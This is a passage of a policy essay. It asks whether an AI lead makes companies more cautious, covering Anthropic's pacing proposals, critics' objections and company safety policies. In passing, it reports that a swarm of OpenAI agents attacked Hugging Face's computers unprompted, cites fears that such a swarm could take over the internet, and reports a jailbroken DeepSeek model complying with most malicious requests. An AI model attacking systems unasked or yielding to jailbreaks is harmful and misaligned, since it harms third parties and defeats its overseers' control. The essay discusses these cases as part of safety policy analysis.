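First, the Chinese government could use the most advanced AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. Second, a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models before testing them properly, and make governments afraid to regulate. Third, safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

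The second reason matches the one-off models, in which a close rival makes the leader less careful. The paper's evidence, however, is about the laggard. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are consistent with companies cutting corners to catch up. But Chinese companies may also have different priorities or face different rules, and the findings can't show that they would be more careful if they were further behind.

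Trump's conduct four months later counts against the third reason. He believed the American advantage was large and gave it as a reason not to cooperate. Anthropic might answer that a large lead helps only a government that wants an agreement. The paper's claim would then depend on who is in office as much as on the size of the lead.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking tools among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would grow by making membership more attractive and staying outside less so, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A government that took this comparison seriously would have a strong reason to resist being left behind.

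### Jeffrey Ding's objections

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticizes seven assumptions behind the May paper. Several concern timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks armies will be able to field new capabilities within weeks. Ding replies that people have been predicting AGI in two years for as long as he has worked in the field. His research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they spread slowly, and electricity took decades to change how armies worked.

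Restrictions become less attractive if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and the leader would lose its leverage before the lead mattered. In the earlier made-up example, chip controls held China back for only four years, which would suit someone who expects the decisive period to fall within those years.

Ding also doubts that a Chinese model near the frontier would put China ahead in using AI. Chinese businesses, for example, adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He rejects the idea of a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI system because the two countries' products are already mixed. For example, the American company Perplexity has offered its customers a Chinese model.

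He is least persuasive on the safety of a large lead. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding competitors can reduce risk when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own capability, but that finding concerns the number of teams, not the distance between them. In the same model, a leader that is further ahead takes more care when the gap is public, which supports Anthropic's position.

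His stronger argument is that tighter chip controls will undermine work with China on safety, especially if checks built into chips turn out to be a good way to verify agreements. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile but thinks Anthropic should admit this downside.

The May paper anticipated part of this, arguing that controls have done little to speed up China's chip industry, since Beijing began its largest industrial programmes years before the controls existed. A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding barely considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. That objection gained support in November, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The finding shows that capabilities can grow quickly, but not that armies and businesses will adopt them quickly, and Ding's historical evidence is about adoption.

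### Amodei's call to slow down

In September Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could take over the internet. Pausing had made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

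His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support, partly because the law makes some kinds of coordination difficult.
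3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic first offered to let others monitor it. It offered to slow down in a later step, which also binds its American rivals.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company sells chips to nearly all of them, dismissed the risks as overblown. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to help develop the tools for an internationally coordinated slowdown, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

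### Whether a lead can be kept and spent

Wanting a lead is consistent with wanting to slow down if the leader is willing to use up the lead by slowing down. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic had hoped in May to secure a lead of the same length.

But the United States can't use the same months of its lead both for safety work and to keep China far behind. In the May paper's favourable scenario, the United States is still 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and its lead is growing. Suppose it has a lead of 18 months and spends 12 of them on caution, while China keeps advancing at its normal pace. Its lead would shrink to six months, which is about what it has now and close to the race the paper warns against. The paper also describes the competition as having no finish line, so there is no obvious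 moment when the leader could safely start using up its lead.

In late 2026 the American lead in released models was only about three to nine months, too short to allow a slowdown of a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than that lead could cover, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

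Amodei and Lifland both want the United States to stay ahead of China if there is no deal, but they disagree about what to do first. Amodei wants to restrict China now and coordinate with it as far as possible, whereas Lifland would first offer a deal and keep most of the pressure in reserve. Lifland's approach gives an agreement a better chance if restrictions make China more hostile or suspicious, but Amodei's is safer if China would use the negotiations to catch up.

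IFP also combines the two aims. It recommends tightening controls to gain time and leverage, and working with China on guidelines and verification. It would slow only the parts of automated AI research that cross a danger threshold, and move the freed staff and chips to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. A leader that did this would give up less than one that stopped all development.

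Parrack argues that the lead that matters is in compute, which a pause doesn't use up. If so, the United States could also resolve the conflict by slowing down and pulling ahead again later, provided its export controls held in the meantime.

Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that if AI may escape human control, as Amodei warns, the country that builds it first may not control it either. A lead would then protect that country only if it had used the lead to make AI controllable.

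### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that meant to use its lead to work on safety could state in advance the conditions under which it would do so. The safety policies of the three leading American companies include such conditions, though in two of the policies they concern what rivals do rather than who is ahead.

| Company | Condition | Consequence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | It leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | It delays development | Anthropic's leaders |
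| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It "may adjust" its own requirements | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | It may not follow all of its own framework | Google |

Anthropic's condition replaced a stricter promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals were doing. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in February 2026 that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy also promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts.

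The new condition is the clearest example of a rule that makes a company's duty to be careful depend on its position relative to its rivals. Doubt about who leads can weaken such a rule. If three companies are nearly level and each thinks another may have a better unreleased model, none of them has to delay. The rule also gives a company that would rather not delay a reason to doubt its own lead.

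Outside evaluators who worked inside all three companies could reduce this doubt by comparing the companies without revealing any company's secrets to the others.

OpenAI's condition can spread carelessness, because one reckless company, even one that is well behind, could give the leader grounds to lower its standards. To limit this, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualifies, and OpenAI has gone on competing.

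### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics suspect that leading companies ask for regulation in order to keep rivals out. Sacks said that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that lock in an early advantage and hold back newer rivals. He added that the companies feared being sued for the damage their products might cause. Marc Andreessen, who invests in start-ups and so has his own interest in light regulation, had made a similar charge in 2023. He compared AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere reformers campaigned for it.

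Karpf (2026) shares this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but concludes instead that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

Trump's objection conflicts with Sacks's claim that the rules would protect leading companies from newcomers. Trump implied that the rules would ruin those companies, asking when business leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

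Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture but says it has tried to put caution ahead of speed. Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking anyone's permission. Amodei answers that one company's restraint isn't enough, because the others would carry on.

Four kinds of evidence could help to tell the motives apart:

- *Who pays.* Amodei's June proposal would require outside testing only for models above a certain amount of compute. This spares small companies, but it would still burden a newcomer that tried to reach the frontier.
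- *What happens to the gap.* Licences and audits can raise rivals' costs while the leader pulls further ahead. A limit on the most capable models would let rivals catch up, so a company that only wanted protection would oppose it.
- *When the company asked.* Amodei called for regulation in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This counts against the idea that Anthropic wants rules only because it leads. But he began to call for a slowdown only in 2026, when Anthropic was at or near the front and AI progress was also speeding up, so the timing fits either motive.
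- *Whether it acts alone.* A company that gives up something valuable before its rivals have to shows more than one that merely asks for a law.

The support of OpenAI, Google and xAI is weak evidence about motives, since all three are established companies that might gain from keeping others out. Start-ups and developers of open-weight models would be better judges of whether a particular rule excluded them.

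### What leaders have given up

Leading AI companies have delayed or limited releases several times. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months on testing and safety work before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

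In the first of these cases, a company that believed it was ahead held back until others had caught up. This fits the expectation that a lead makes a company more careful. But a company that delays a release can keep training stronger models, so its lead in capability may grow even as it gives up sales and publicity.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that training will not start before January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay, which will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026)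 reports that the company is also moving over 100 people to safety work and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial".

Six weeks is a substantial delay relative to Anthropic's lead. At the usual rate of progress, it amounts to about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, where Anthropic was only tied for first in October. If its rivals don't wait, Anthropic could fall behind. The delay would hurt it less if it has a larger lead in unreleased models, which it may. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started.

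Slowing down does not yet seem to have required a painful financial sacrifice from Anthropic. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the company's share price rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have liked the caution or something else in the news.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build it, and he wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic could also lengthen its own wait.

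Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new offer to slowing down to 85. If AI needs six more generations to reach the critical level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most, and less in practice because Anthropic can keep using older models for the same research. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, but longer than the American lead over China, which helps explain why he wants other countries to slow down too.

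Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but 60 to 90 days if the law makes everyone in the country wait, which shows how much its caution depends on its rivals. Lotz reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but that commitment does not delay the release of a model.

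The American government has claimed a lead more loudly than any company, and has used the claim to justify pressing on. It has delayed the release of particular models for security reasons, and shut off two of Anthropic's models for a few weeks in June, but it has not slowed the development of new ones. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore the clearest case so far of a possible leader delaying development itself. Anthropic will face a harder test in January if its safeguards still aren't ready and a rival has moved ahead, because its February 2026 policy requires a delay only while it leads.
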